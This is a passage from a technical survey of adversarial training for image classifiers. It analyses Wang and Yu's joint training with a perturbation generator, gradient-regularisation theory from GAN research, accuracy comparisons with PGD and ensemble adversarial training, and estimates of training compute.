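The matrix $\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}F$ contains the mixed second derivatives, which measure how the classifier's gradient changes when the generator moves. It has a row for each classifier parameter and a column for each generator parameter, so two networks with a million parameters each would need a trillion entries. But the update needs only the product of this matrix with one vector. Software can compute the product exactly by differentiating through the gradient, a technique called double backpropagation. Wang and Yu found it faster to approximate the product with a finite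 difference:

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}F\; v \;\approx\; \frac{\nabla_\theta F(\theta, \phi_k + h v) - \nabla_\theta F(\theta, \phi_k)}{h}, \qquad v = \nabla_\phi F(\theta, \phi_k).$$

The trainer shifts the generator by a small step $h$ along the generator's own gradient, computes the classifier's gradient again, and divides the change in that gradient by $h$. If $h$ is too small, the two classifier gradients are almost equal, which causes numerical errors. Wang and Yu set $h = \eta_G/10$, a tenth of the generator's learning rate, so that the difference reflects the curvature over distances similar to those the generator moves.

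Putting the approximation into the update shows how sensitive it is. The classifier follows the direction

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\gamma}{h}\Big)\nabla_\theta F(\theta,\phi_k) + \frac{\gamma}{h}\,\nabla_\theta F(\theta,\phi_k+hv).$$

With the MNIST and SVHN settings, $h$ is 0.001 and $\gamma/h$ is 10. The classifier therefore follows ten times its gradient against the shifted generator, minus nine times its gradient against the current one. With the CIFAR-10 settings, the factors are 50 and 49. Both gradients must come from the same batch, and any randomness in the networks must be identical in both passes. Otherwise the update multiplies any random difference between the two gradients by 10 or 50.

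The right value of γ also depends on whether the code sums or averages the loss. Wang and Yu's formula sums over images, while most training code averages. For a batch of 64, switching from the average to the sum multiplies the loss by 64 and the squared gradient by 4,096, so the same γ makes the penalty 64 times as strong relative to the loss.

The penalty does not move the solutions of the game. At a saddle point $\nabla_\phi F$ is zero, and so are the penalty and its derivative, which contains $\nabla_\phi F$ as a factor. Nor does the penalty create new places for training to come to rest. The generator's own update has no penalty, so it stops only where $\nabla_\phi F = 0$. The extra term in the classifier's update then disappears, and the classifier stops only where $\nabla_\theta F = 0$, just as it would without the penalty. (The penalty can still change which of these resting places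 attract the training and which repel it.)

The classifier can lower the penalty through gradient masking, though, without resisting perturbations any better. The generator's gradient depends on the gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels, so the classifier can reduce the penalty by making those pixel gradients uninformative. A weight as small as 0.01 only weakly encourages this, but the possibility is one more reason to test the finished classifier with attacks that don't rely on its gradients.

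### Training against a generator one step ahead

Gradient regularisation can also be understood as a form of foresight. Suppose the generator took one plain gradient step of size γ, to

$$\phi^+ = \phi_k + \gamma\,\nabla_\phi F(\theta,\phi_k),$$

and the classifier then trained against $\phi^+$ as a fixed opponent. A first-order Taylor expansion of its gradient gives

$$\nabla_\theta F(\theta,\phi^+) = \nabla_\theta F(\theta,\phi_k) + \gamma\,\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}F\;\nabla_\phi F + O(\gamma^2).$$

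The first two terms on the right are the penalised update. So, to first order, the classifier trains against the generator as it will be after its next small step. When $h = \gamma$, the finite-difference formula gives this result exactly, because the gradient against the current generator cancels.

Whether the trainer treats $\phi^+$ as fixed changes the size of the effect. The generator's step depends on θ because the gradient it follows comes from the classifier. If the trainer also differentiates through that dependence, the mixed term appears twice, and a penalty of weight γ corresponds to a look-ahead step of γ/2 instead of γ.

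### Two networks with one parameter each

A game with two parameters shows why the networks circle and how fast the penalty stops them. The classifier has one parameter θ, the generator has one parameter φ, and $F(\theta,\phi) = \theta\phi$. The classifier changes θ to lower $F$, and the generator changes φ to raise it. The only saddle point is θ = φ = 0.

With alternating updates and a step size of 0.1, each iteration computes

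$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + 0.1\,\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - 0.1\,\phi .$$

Starting from θ = 1 and φ = 0, the generator moves to φ = 0.1 and the classifier to θ = 0.99. The next iteration gives φ = 0.199 and θ ≈ 0.970. By the time θ reaches 0, φ has grown to about 1, so the classifier keeps moving into negative values. The generator then reverses direction, and the pair returns to near its starting point after about 63 iterations. It does not converge to the saddle point, because $\theta^2 + \phi^2 + 0.1\,\theta\phi$ stays constant, which keeps the pair on a nearly circular ellipse.

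Now add the penalty. The generator's gradient is θ, so the penalty is $(\gamma/2)\theta^2$ and the classifier's update becomes $\theta \leftarrow \theta - 0.1(\phi + \gamma\theta)$. A whole iteration multiplies the pair by a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \phi\end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0.99-0.1\gamma & -0.1\\ 0.1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \phi\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each iteration multiplies areas by the determinant, $0.99 - 0.1\gamma + 0.01 = 1 - 0.1\gamma$. For any γ below 1.9, the path is a spiral, and each iteration multiplies the distance to the solution by $\sqrt{1-0.1\gamma}$ on average. Halving that distance takes about 1,390 iterations with Wang and Yu's γ of 0.01 and about 13 with γ = 1.

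The order of the updates matters. If both networks update simultaneously, from the previous values, the determinant becomes $1 - 0.1\gamma + 0.01$, which is below 1 only if γ is greater than the step size, 0.1. With γ = 0.01, simultaneous updates spiral outwards and double the distance from the solution about every 155 iterations. If the two networks have different learning rates, γ has to exceed the generator's learning rate.

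The effect of γ depends on how strongly the two networks affect each other, so a γ of 0.01 may not be as weak as these figures suggest. For $F = c\,\theta\phi$, the shrinking factor is $\sqrt{1-0.1\gamma c^2}$. With $c = 10$, a γ of 0.01 halves the distance in about 13 iterations, compared with 1,390 when $c = 1$. Real networks have millions of such couplings of different strengths, so the penalty probably damps the strong ones quickly and has little effect on the weak ones.

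Taking more generator steps does not remove the circling in this game. Mescheder and colleagues (2018) prove this more generally for alternating updates. When the generator takes $n_g$ steps and the discriminator $n_d$ steps, all of size $\eta$, the linearised updates neither shrink nor grow if $\eta\sqrt{n_g n_d}$ is at most 2 (in units where the coupling is 1), and diverge above that. Five generator steps of size 0.1 for each discriminator step give 0.22, so the pair keeps circling. Wang and Yu's extra steps and their penalty therefore solve different problems.

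### Where the penalty comes from

Wang and Yu adapted their penalty from Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*. That paper studied what happens when both players take gradient steps near a solution. There the updates behave almost like multiplication by a matrix, whose eigenvalues determine the path. For an eigenvalue $-a \pm ib$ of the linearised game, $a$ gives the rate at which the players approach the solution and $b$ the rate at which they rotate around it. Simultaneous updates converge only if the step size is below

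$$\frac{2a}{a^2+b^2}.$$

If $a$ is zero, no step size works, and if $b$ is much larger than $a$, the step has to be tiny. In the θφ game without a penalty, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. With the penalty, $a = \gamma/2$ and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, so the limit on the step size is γ, which agrees with the calculation above. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger measured the eigenvalues of a small trained GAN and found most of them very close to the purely rotating case, $a = 0$.

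Their remedy, consensus optimisation, collects the gradients of both players in one vector $v$ and adds $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|v\|^2$ to each player's loss. Minimising $\|v\|^2$ alone worked badly because it can also converge to points that are not solutions. Adding it to the ordinary losses damped the rotation while still training each player on its own objective. On a toy distribution of eight clusters, ordinary training jumped from cluster to cluster, while consensus optimisation converged smoothly with γ = 10, a thousand times the value Wang and Yu used.

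Wang and Yu kept only part of this. They added a penalty on the generator's gradient to the classifier's loss, but did not penalise the classifier's own gradient or add a penalty to the generator's loss. They report that this was enough to stabilise training. In the θφ game with very small steps, the full version approaches the solution twice as fast for the same γ because it damps both parameters.

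Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, independently proposed a penalty that is a closer match in form. They penalised the generator, which is the minimising player in an ordinary GAN, for the size of the discriminator's gradient, so that its updates would account for the discriminator's response. In Wang and Yu's game, the classifier minimises and is penalised for the size of the generator's gradient. With the networks exchanged, the two formulas differ only by a factor of two in how the weight is written.

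Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, with a small enough weight, training converges to a solution if it starts close enough to one. But their proof assumes that, at the solution, the discriminator can no longer distinguish real data from artificial data and so gives all of it a score of zero. The output of a ten-class classifier at its best is far from uniform, so the theorem does not apply to Wang and Yu's game.

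### What the 2018 convergence paper added

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin studied which known GAN training methods converge. Earlier proofs had assumed that real and generated images spread over the same region of image space. Their 2018 paper uses a simple example to show that this assumption is necessary. The example has one real data point at 0, a generator that outputs a single number and a discriminator with a single weight. Near the solution, the example reduces to the θφ game, and ordinary training never converges.

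The paper also reports that, for deep networks, the consensus optimisation penalty can introduce new points that attract training but are not solutions of the game. Wang and Yu's one-sided version avoids new resting points, for the reason given above. According to the 2018 paper, training may also behave better at resting points that are not equilibria if only one player is penalised.

Its own recommendation was a different and simpler penalty, on the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input image:

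$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{real}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{artificial}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big].$$

$R_1$ makes the discriminator flat around real images, and $R_2$ makes it flat around generated ones. With either one, training provably converges if it starts close enough to a solution. $R_1$ also made it possible to train a GAN on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Without it, training soon led to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image.

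### Other remedies

In the θφ game, an input penalty and Wang and Yu's penalty both equal $(\gamma/2)$ times the square of the classifier's weight. They differ in real networks because Wang and Yu's penalty includes pixel gradients only through the generator and summed over the batch. It therefore omits gradients that the generator cannot exploit, and contributions from different pictures can cancel. An input penalty includes every pixel gradient of every picture.

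Input-gradient penalties also suit classifiers less well than discriminators. A GAN's discriminator should be flat at the solution, so the $R_1$ penalty is zero there. A classifier's output has to change between a cat and a dog, and its loss usually keeps some slope, so penalising that slope shifts the solution. The shift may be desirable, because FGSM raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients, and smaller gradients therefore reduce the damage from small perturbations. But the penalty would then be a second defence, and an experimenter could no longer attribute the robustness to joint training alone.

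Using separate learning rates requires no extra computation, but in the θφ game it only changes the shape of the path. With plain gradient steps and Wang and Yu's CIFAR-10 rates, 0.1 for θ and 0.002 for φ, the circle becomes an ellipse on which θ swings about seven times as far as φ. The 2018 paper likewise found that separate rates did not help its one-point GAN converge. They can still help balance the two networks by keeping the generator from falling behind.

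Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input, which limits how fast the discriminator's output can change. Such a limit does not prevent circling by itself. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin proved that a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator has a limited slope, also fails to converge in their example if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps, since its best weight jumps from −1 to 1 whenever the generator crosses the real data point. Limiting the slope of a robust classifier also limits how much a perturbation can change its scores, but the guarantee is loose. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, and a network built only from such normalised layers could still change its output by that distance.

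Unrolled updates compute several future steps of the opponent and train against the result, differentiating through every step, so memory and time grow with the number of steps. Gradient regularisation is the first-order version with one step, as the Taylor expansion showed. Nagarajan and Kolter compared their penalty with ten unrolled steps on the eight-cluster problem. The penalised generator quickly spread over all the clusters, while the unrolled one covered a few before it redistributed its output. They concluded that the penalty could match the slower method. This may not hold in games where the loss curves sharply, because one first-order step cannot capture everything that ten real steps would.

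Adding random noise to both real and artificial images also makes the one-point GAN converge. In joint training, this would mean adding noise to both clean and perturbed images. It would be easy to try, but noise also makes classifiers less sensitive to small changes, so, as with an input penalty, it would be harder to tell where the robustness comes from.

### Recommendations from recent GAN training

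Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that the 2018 recommendation was not enough. They trained small GANs on StackedMNIST, whose images combine three digits into 1,000 equally common types. Training with $R_1$ alone diverged at every penalty weight they tried between 0.1 and 100, but adding $R_2$ made it stable. With both penalties, a GAN trained with the ordinary loss produced 693 of the 1,000 types, and one trained with a relativistic loss, which scores each artificial image relative to a real one, produced all 1,000.

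Training with $R_1$ alone diverged, although theory guarantees convergence near a solution. Huang and colleagues explain that early training is far from one. A powerful discriminator can be flat around the real images and extremely steep around the artificial ones, and in the failed runs its gradient on the artificial images exploded. The θφ game also describes only behaviour near a saddle point, so it may not predict early training.

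The closest counterpart in joint training would be to penalise the classifier's pixel gradients on both clean and perturbed pictures. Wang and Yu's penalty acts only on perturbed pictures, because the clean loss does not depend on the generator, but that is the side on which the GANs in the experiment failed. The relativistic loss has no obvious counterpart, since a classifier compares each picture with a label, not with another picture.

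Huang and colleagues also recommend a small learning rate, no momentum and no normalisation layers in either network. They report that training often fails if these recommendations are ignored or the gradient penalty is left out. They single out batch normalisation, which rescales each image's features using the average and spread over the batch, because it makes the output for one image depend on the others. Their final model, R3GAN, needs none of the tricks of StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, and produces better images of faces with a network of about the same size.

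Wang and Yu depart from this advice by using batch normalisation in their generators and momentum in the generator's optimiser on all three datasets. In the θφ game, with alternating updates and a step size of 0.01, giving both players momentum of 0.9 turns the circle into an outward spiral that doubles in size about every 24 iterations. A penalty with γ = 0.01 hardly slows it. Wang and Yu nevertheless trained usable classifiers with this step size and momentum on MNIST and SVHN. The damping may have come from the clean loss and weight decay, which pull the classifier towards particular parameters and have no counterpart in the θφ game. If joint training is unstable, removing momentum and batch normalisation is still a sensible first change.

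### Which remedies have a record with perturbation generators

Most of the evidence above comes from GANs that produce images. There is less evidence on perturbation generators, and much of it consists of settings that researchers chose without testing alternatives. Lee and colleagues gave the two networks very different learning rates, and Baytaş and Deb alternated single steps. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) also trains a classifier and a generator of adversarial examples by plain alternating gradient descent. Zhao and colleagues paired two generators without including a single-generator baseline.

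Jia and colleagues ran the clearest controlled experiment on balancing the two networks, varying how often they updated the generator. Their best ratio was one generator update per 20 classifier updates, while Wang and Yu used five generator updates per classifier update, so no single ratio suits every kind of generator.

The evidence for gradient regularisation itself is weaker. Wang and Yu report no run without the penalty and do not compare values of γ, beyond remarking that 0.01 worked well on several datasets. It is therefore unclear how much the penalty contributed to their accuracies, or whether the extra generator steps alone would have been enough. *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021) applies the two-sided penalty of consensus optimisation to an adversarial network for communications, which at least extends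 its use beyond image generation. A useful ablation for classifiers would train the same networks with γ at 0, 0.01 and 1, with one and five generator steps, and with several random seeds for each combination.

### Signs of failure during training

A generator loss that stops rising can mean that the classifier has become robust or that the generator is stuck. If the loss no longer increases over the five inner steps, the trainer can freeze the classifier and train a copy of the generator for a few hundred more steps. If the loss then rises clearly, the generator had only fallen behind and needs more steps or a higher learning rate. If it stays flat but PGD finds a much higher loss on the same pictures, the generator is stuck or too small. The trainer can also check how many of the generator's outputs are close to −1 or 1, where the tanh layer passes back almost no gradient.

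Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, because a classifier trained against a useless generator scores well on clean data but fails under attack, as happened with Jiang and colleagues' image-only generator.

Oscillating losses suggest that the networks are circling, but alone they do not prove that training has failed. In the 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, the losses of a conventionally trained GAN fluctuated strongly, while consensus optimisation kept them almost constant. Yet image quality improved at a similar rate with both methods and ended only slightly higher with consensus optimisation.

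Running the classifier against saved copies of earlier generators is a better test. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) describes repeated rounds in which an attacker computed new adversarial examples and a defender retrained on them. Each new defence could work very well against the latest attack but not necessarily against older ones. If the current classifier resists the current generator but fails against one from 10,000 iterations earlier, the networks are cycling. Mixing perturbations from old generators into the batch or increasing γ may then help. A sudden increase in the classifier's gradient on perturbed pictures is a more urgent warning, because Huang and colleagues' failed runs diverged that way.

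FGSM and PGD accuracy should stay reasonably close together. If FGSM accuracy keeps rising while PGD accuracy stalls or falls, the classifier is learning to resist little beyond simple one-step patterns. Zhao and colleagues saw this happen slowly, while Jia and colleagues saw a complete collapse. Wang and Yu report both accuracies only for finished classifiers. Their MNIST classifier kept 94.66% accuracy under FGSM and 87.09% under PGD, but their SVHN classifier kept 91.51% and only 37.97%. Measuring both during training could have shown whether the SVHN gap was there from the start or opened later. If it opened later, an earlier checkpoint would have been the better classifier to keep. Running ten-step PGD on a few hundred held-out images every thousand iterations takes little time compared with the training.

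## Accuracy and cost against projected-gradient training

Wang and Yu compared joint training with PGD adversarial training on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each dataset, they trained three classifiers of the same design: one on clean images only, one on PGD-perturbed images, and one jointly with a network that generates perturbations.

PGD took ten steps of ε/4 each in both training and testing. At the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/256, each step moves a pixel value by 2 levels, so four steps in the same direction use up the budget. PGD training has an advantage in the PGD test because its classifier was trained on the same attack, while the jointly trained classifier was not trained on PGD perturbations.

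For the black-box tests, Wang and Yu trained a copy of each of the three classifiers, using the same architecture and training method but a different random seed. They ran FGSM and PGD on the copies and applied the perturbations to the original classifiers, so each original faced six transfer attacks. To train such copies, an attacker must know the architecture and the training data, which is more than an outsider usually knows, but the attacks never query the target classifier.

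### White-box accuracy

| Data and classifier | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.40% | 23.70% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | PGD | 98.70% | 95.46% | 92.92% |
| MNIST | Joint | 99.32% | 94.66% | 87.09% |
| CIFAR-10, small | Ordinary | 91.59% | 57.31% | 1.32% |
| CIFAR-10, small | PGD | 75.30% | 47.63% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, small | Joint | 91.08% | 72.81% | 44.28% |
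| CIFAR-10, wide | Ordinary | 94.69% | 62.36% | 1.08% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | PGD | 83.50% | 67.92% | 60.15% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Joint | 91.32% | 73.77% | 49.55% |
| CIFAR-100, wide | PGD | 66.68% | 45.54% | 38.36% |
| CIFAR-100, wide | Joint | 80.21% | 57.21% | 30.27% |

On both wide networks, the jointly trained classifier is more accurate on clean images and under FGSM, while the PGD-trained classifier is more accurate under PGD. On CIFAR-10, joint training gains about 8 points over PGD training on clean images and loses about 11 under PGD. On CIFAR-100, it gains almost 14 and loses 8.

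On SVHN, joint training reached 96.34% accuracy on clean images, 91.51% under FGSM and 37.97% under PGD. PGD training did better under PGD and worse on the other two. On CIFAR-100 with the small network, joint training reached 70.99%, 41.86% and 18.25%, and PGD training again did better only under PGD. MNIST is easy enough that PGD training reduces clean accuracy by less than a percentage point, and there it did better under both FGSM and PGD.

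Wang and Yu attribute the pattern to limited capacity, since a network of fixed size has trouble doing well on both clean pictures and very hard perturbed ones, and PGD perturbations are particularly hard to train against. Mądry and colleagues similarly hold that a robust decision boundary can be much more complicated than one that only separates the clean pictures. The objective may also matter. If Wang and Yu's PGD baseline followed the min-max formula, which has no clean loss, adding one would reduce its deficit on clean pictures.

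### Problems with the small CIFAR-10 comparison

The small CIFAR-10 network is the only setting in which joint training has the best result in all three columns. The main part of the paper reports this network, and the appendix reports the wide-network results. There are several reasons not to rely on the small-network result.

The PGD baseline is poor. Under FGSM, it is almost 10 points less accurate than the undefended classifier, which should not happen if PGD training has worked. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had 87.3% accuracy on clean pictures, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 46% under the strongest attack they tried, but it was much larger. Wang and Yu describe their small network as a version of ResNet-18, a common residual network with about 11 million parameters, but the layers they list add up to only about 260,000 weights (assuming two convolutions in each residual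 block). Their wide network has ten times as many filters in every layer, and so about 26 million weights. Switching to the wide network raised the accuracy of PGD training by 8 points on clean pictures and 19 under PGD, whereas joint training gained 0.2 and 5. The small-network results mainly show that PGD training needs more capacity than joint training does.

Wang and Yu's text also contradicts their table. They write that the PGD-trained model has the best accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. This is true of the wide network, but in the table the small PGD-trained network is 3 points behind the jointly trained one. Either the sentence or a number in the table is wrong, and which one cannot be determined from the paper.

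Which method is more accurate depends on which joint-training run is used. Joint training is 3 points ahead of PGD training with the main experiment's 44.28%, but 8 points behind with the 33.38% from the later experiment on generator inputs. A different optimiser might explain the gap between the two runs. The main experiment used Adam for the generator, while the later one used SGD with momentum when the generators attacked a fixed classifier. Wang and Yu do not specify which optimiser they used when they trained those generators jointly.

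Some of the difference may be due to chance. The copies that Wang and Yu trained for the transfer attacks give a rough idea of how much results vary with the random seed. On clean images, the two jointly trained classifiers reached 91.08% and 89.21%, the two ordinary ones 91.59% and 90.54%, and the two PGD-trained ones 75.30% and 75.71%. Accuracy under attack could vary more, but Wang and Yu report no repeated measurements of it. The choice of test images matters less, because the standard error of an accuracy near 44% on 10,000 images is about half a percentage point.

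The MNIST results contain a smaller discrepancy. Joint training has a clean accuracy of 99.32% in the main table and 99.03% in the comparison with ensemble adversarial training, although the other eight figures in the two rows match.

### Where the claim of black-box parity holds

Wang and Yu claim that joint training performs on par with PGD training against black-box attacks. Whether this holds depends on how one interprets the results of the six transfer attacks. The table gives each classifier's lowest accuracy under any of these attacks and how far that falls below its clean accuracy. The last column excludes attacks from the copy trained by the same method as the target.

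| Data and classifier | Training | Lowest accuracy | Drop from clean | Lowest without the same-method copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 95.01% | 3.69 | 95.78% |
| MNIST | Joint | 95.24% | 4.08 | 95.24% |
| CIFAR-10, small | PGD | 55.72% | 19.58 | 73.09% |
| CIFAR-10, small | Joint | 66.74% | 24.34 | 74.04% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | PGD | 68.82% | 14.68 | 78.59% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Joint | 62.71% | 28.61 | 76.00% |
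| CIFAR-100, wide | PGD | 49.77% | 16.91 | 62.44% |
| CIFAR-100, wide | Joint | 40.27% | 39.94 | 58.27% |

On MNIST, the two methods perform equally well. On the small CIFAR-10 network, joint training is 11 points better in the worst case, but the baseline it is compared with is weak. On the wide networks, PGD training is better by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 9 on CIFAR-100. The drop from clean accuracy is smaller for PGD training in every row.

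Lowest accuracy is the better measure for choosing a classifier, because it counts the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. The drop from clean accuracy is more informative about the defence. Joint training starts from a higher clean accuracy, so it can lose far more pictures to an attack and still finish close to PGD training. Neither measure is a guarantee, since an attacker could try all six perturbations on each picture and use whichever works.

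The two methods are closest in accuracy when the attacker does not know how the defender trained the classifier. When perturbations from a copy trained the same way are excluded, the methods are within about a point of each other on MNIST and the small CIFAR-10 network, within 3 points on the wide one and within about 4 on CIFAR-100. Wang and Yu noticed that the most effective perturbations usually come from a copy trained the same way, although their own MNIST classifier did worst against perturbations from the PGD-trained copy. They suggest that hiding the training method could be an important part of a black-box defence. This secrecy is fragile, however, because an attacker can train a copy with each published method and try them all.

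Some of the transfer attacks are also weak tests, because the undefended classifier resists them at least as well as the jointly trained one. Against perturbations that PGD computed on the PGD-trained copy, the small undefended CIFAR-10 classifier had 75.06% accuracy and the jointly trained one had 74.04%. On the wide network, the undefended classifier had 82.82% and the jointly trained one had 76.00%. Attacks from the ordinary copy are a better test. PGD on that copy left the small undefended classifier with 22.88% accuracy and the jointly trained one with 79.48%, so joint training does protect against perturbations from ordinary classifiers.

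SVHN is different because perturbations from the PGD-trained copy were the strongest against every classifier. They reduced the jointly trained classifier's accuracy from 96.34% to 57.52%, while PGD perturbations from a jointly trained copy reduced it to 81.68%. Wang and Yu report that joint training still did best under most of the transfer attacks on this dataset, except PGD from the jointly trained copy. White-box FGSM left the jointly trained classifier with 91.51% accuracy, but FGSM perturbations from the PGD-trained copy left it with 75.34%. This is a warning sign for the next section, because the white-box attack was weaker even though the attacker had more information.

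### Ensemble adversarial training

Wang and Yu also compared their method with ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses* (2018). Ensemble adversarial training computes perturbations on one or more already trained classifiers, then trains a new classifier on both the original and the perturbed pictures. The earlier classifiers do not change, so the new one learns from a fixed set of examples.

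Wang and Yu's version used a single source, the undefended classifier, and three attacks. One was PGD. Another was FGSM, with the label that the classifier considered most likely in place of the correct label. This substitution avoids label leaking, in which an FGSM perturbation computed from the correct label carries a trace of that label, and the classifier learns to read the trace instead of resisting the perturbation. Jiang and colleagues describe label leaking as a flaw that ruins adversarial training with FGSM. The remaining attack takes one step towards the class $y_{LL}$ that the classifier considers least likely:

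$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi\big(x - \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(D_\theta(x), y_{LL}))\big).$$

The minus sign makes the step lower the loss for $y_{LL}$, so the classifier becomes more inclined to choose that class.

The last three columns of the next table give accuracy under PGD perturbations computed from the ordinary, PGD-trained and jointly trained copies. The CIFAR-10 figures are for the small network.

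| Data | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | From ordinary | From PGD-trained | From jointly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ensemble | 98.65% | 2.52% | 0.00% | 93.91% | 88.12% | 89.61% |
| MNIST | Joint | 99.03% | 94.66% | 87.09% | 96.19% | 95.24% | 95.78% |
| SVHN | Ensemble | 95.30% | 79.16% | 2.74% | 93.88% | 54.81% | 93.21% |
| SVHN | Joint | 96.34% | 91.51% | 37.97% | 88.04% | 57.52% | 81.68% |
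| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 87.17% | 57.91% | 11.35% | 85.19% | 67.41% | 70.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Joint | 91.08% | 72.81% | 44.28% | 79.48% | 74.04% | 66.74% |

Joint training does far better under white-box attack on all three datasets. Wang and Yu attribute this to its changing adversary, which is plausible because a fixed set of perturbations never targets the weaknesses of the classifier being trained on it. On MNIST, joint training also does better under every transfer attack.

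On SVHN and CIFAR-10, ensemble training is more accurate than joint training under four of the six transfer attacks and less accurate under the two from the PGD-trained copy. Their worst-case accuracies are close, at 54.81% for ensemble training and 57.52% for joint training on SVHN, and 67.41% and 66.74% on CIFAR-10. Ensemble training has a particular advantage against attacks from the ordinary copy, because it trained on perturbations from a classifier that differs from that copy only in its random seed. Wang and Yu concluded that neither a fixed nor a changing set of adversaries is clearly better against black-box attacks. Their ensemble training used only one source model, so several models with different architectures might have done better.

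### Counting passes through the classifier

Wang and Yu's tables contain accuracies but no training times, so estimating the training compute requires counting operations. The usual unit is one forward and one backward pass through the classifier.

Ten-step PGD training needs eleven forward-backward pairs for each classifier update. Joint training with five generator steps needs eight, five for the generator and three for the classifier. The classifier uses one pair on the clean images, one on the perturbed images, and one with the slightly shifted generator for the gradient penalty.

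| Training | Pairs to train or compute the attack | Pairs for the classifier's update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Joint, 5 generator steps | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Joint, 25 generator steps (MNIST) | 25 | 3 | 28 |

By this count, joint training takes about a quarter less computation than PGD training on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but two and a half times as much on MNIST.

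But this count leaves out the generator's own passes. Judging by the layer sizes in Wang and Yu's appendix, a forward pass through the default image generator takes about 490 million multiplications per picture. That is about 16 times as many as the small CIFAR-10 classifier it trains, which takes about 31 million.

A backward pass takes about as many multiplications as a forward pass if it computes only input gradients, and about twice as many if it also computes parameter gradients. By this estimate, an update with ten-step PGD takes as much computation as 23 forward passes through the classifier. A joint training update takes as much as 19 forward passes through the classifier plus 19 through the generator. For the small classifier, that is about 14 times the computation of PGD training.

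The wide classifier needs about a hundred times as many multiplications as the small one. If the generator stays the same size, it adds little to this total, and an update takes almost the same amount of computation with either method. These estimates cover only arithmetic, and actual times also depend on how well the hardware handles each layer. Still, joint training is unlikely to have saved Wang and Yu any time on the small networks.

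Joint training would take much less computation with a smaller generator. Wang and Yu's label generator has 16 filters at its narrowest instead of 64, and a forward pass through it takes about as many multiplications as one through the small classifier. Joint training with it takes about 1.6 times as much computation as training with ten-step PGD. The classifier trained with it was also slightly more accurate under PGD than those trained with the large image generator or the noise generator, so the large generators' extra computation seems not to have improved accuracy in that experiment.

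### Measured training times

Jiang and colleagues timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set for a wide residual network.

| Perturbations in training | Seconds per epoch | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 1.0 |
| Image-only generator | 294 | 2.7 |
| Gradient generator | 618 | 5.8 |
| Two-step gradient generator | 805 | 7.5 |
| PGD | 1,311 | 12.3 |

The gradient generator took less than half as long as PGD, and the two-step generator took about 61% as long. The classifiers trained with them also had higher accuracy under PGD than the PGD baselines. The image-only generator was much faster than both, but the classifier trained with it had no robustness.

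These savings are smaller than expected from the number of classifier passes. The gradient generator needs only one more pair of passes than the image-only generator, yet an epoch took 324 seconds longer. If PGD used ten steps, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 baseline, each step added only about 120 seconds. The gradient generator's input depends on the classifier's parameters, and differentiating through this dependence requires second derivatives. Computing them would explain much of the difference, though the published times alone do not establish the cause. Treating the gradient as a fixed input would avoid the second derivatives.

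The timings use a large classifier and a comparatively small generator, the case that favours generators most. They also cover only one epoch, so a generator that needs more epochs than PGD to produce a robust classifier would lose part of its speed advantage.

### Cheaper ways to use gradients

Ten-step PGD is a slow baseline, and there are much faster ways to train on gradient-based perturbations. The fast adversarial training of Wong and colleagues takes one FGSM step from a random starting point, so each update requires two forward-backward passes, one for the attack and one for the classifier.

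Free adversarial training, the method of *Adversarial Training for Free!*, updates the classifier and the perturbation from a single backward pass, as Shafahi and colleagues did with a universal perturbation. It uses each batch several times in a row and reduces the number of epochs by the same factor, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. As in joint training, the classifier and the attack are learned together, but the attack is an array of pixel changes instead of a network that generates them.

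The best available comparison of these methods is on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Hein and his colleagues created it because testing mistakes often make classifiers look more robust than they are. They restrict the kinds of model that may enter and test entries with AutoAttack, which combines white-box and black-box attacks. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, 43.21% for fast adversarial training and 41.47% for free adversarial training. The latter two methods need less compute and are within 3 points of PGD, and fast training used a smaller network.

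A generator is harder to justify because it has to beat fast training as well as ten-step PGD. Training with Jiang and colleagues' gradient generator took almost six times as long as ordinary training, while fast training should take about twice as long. The best argument for a generator is that fast training sometimes collapses. Jia and colleagues prevented this with a learned starting point for FGSM, and their training took less than a third as long as ten-step PGD.

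### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

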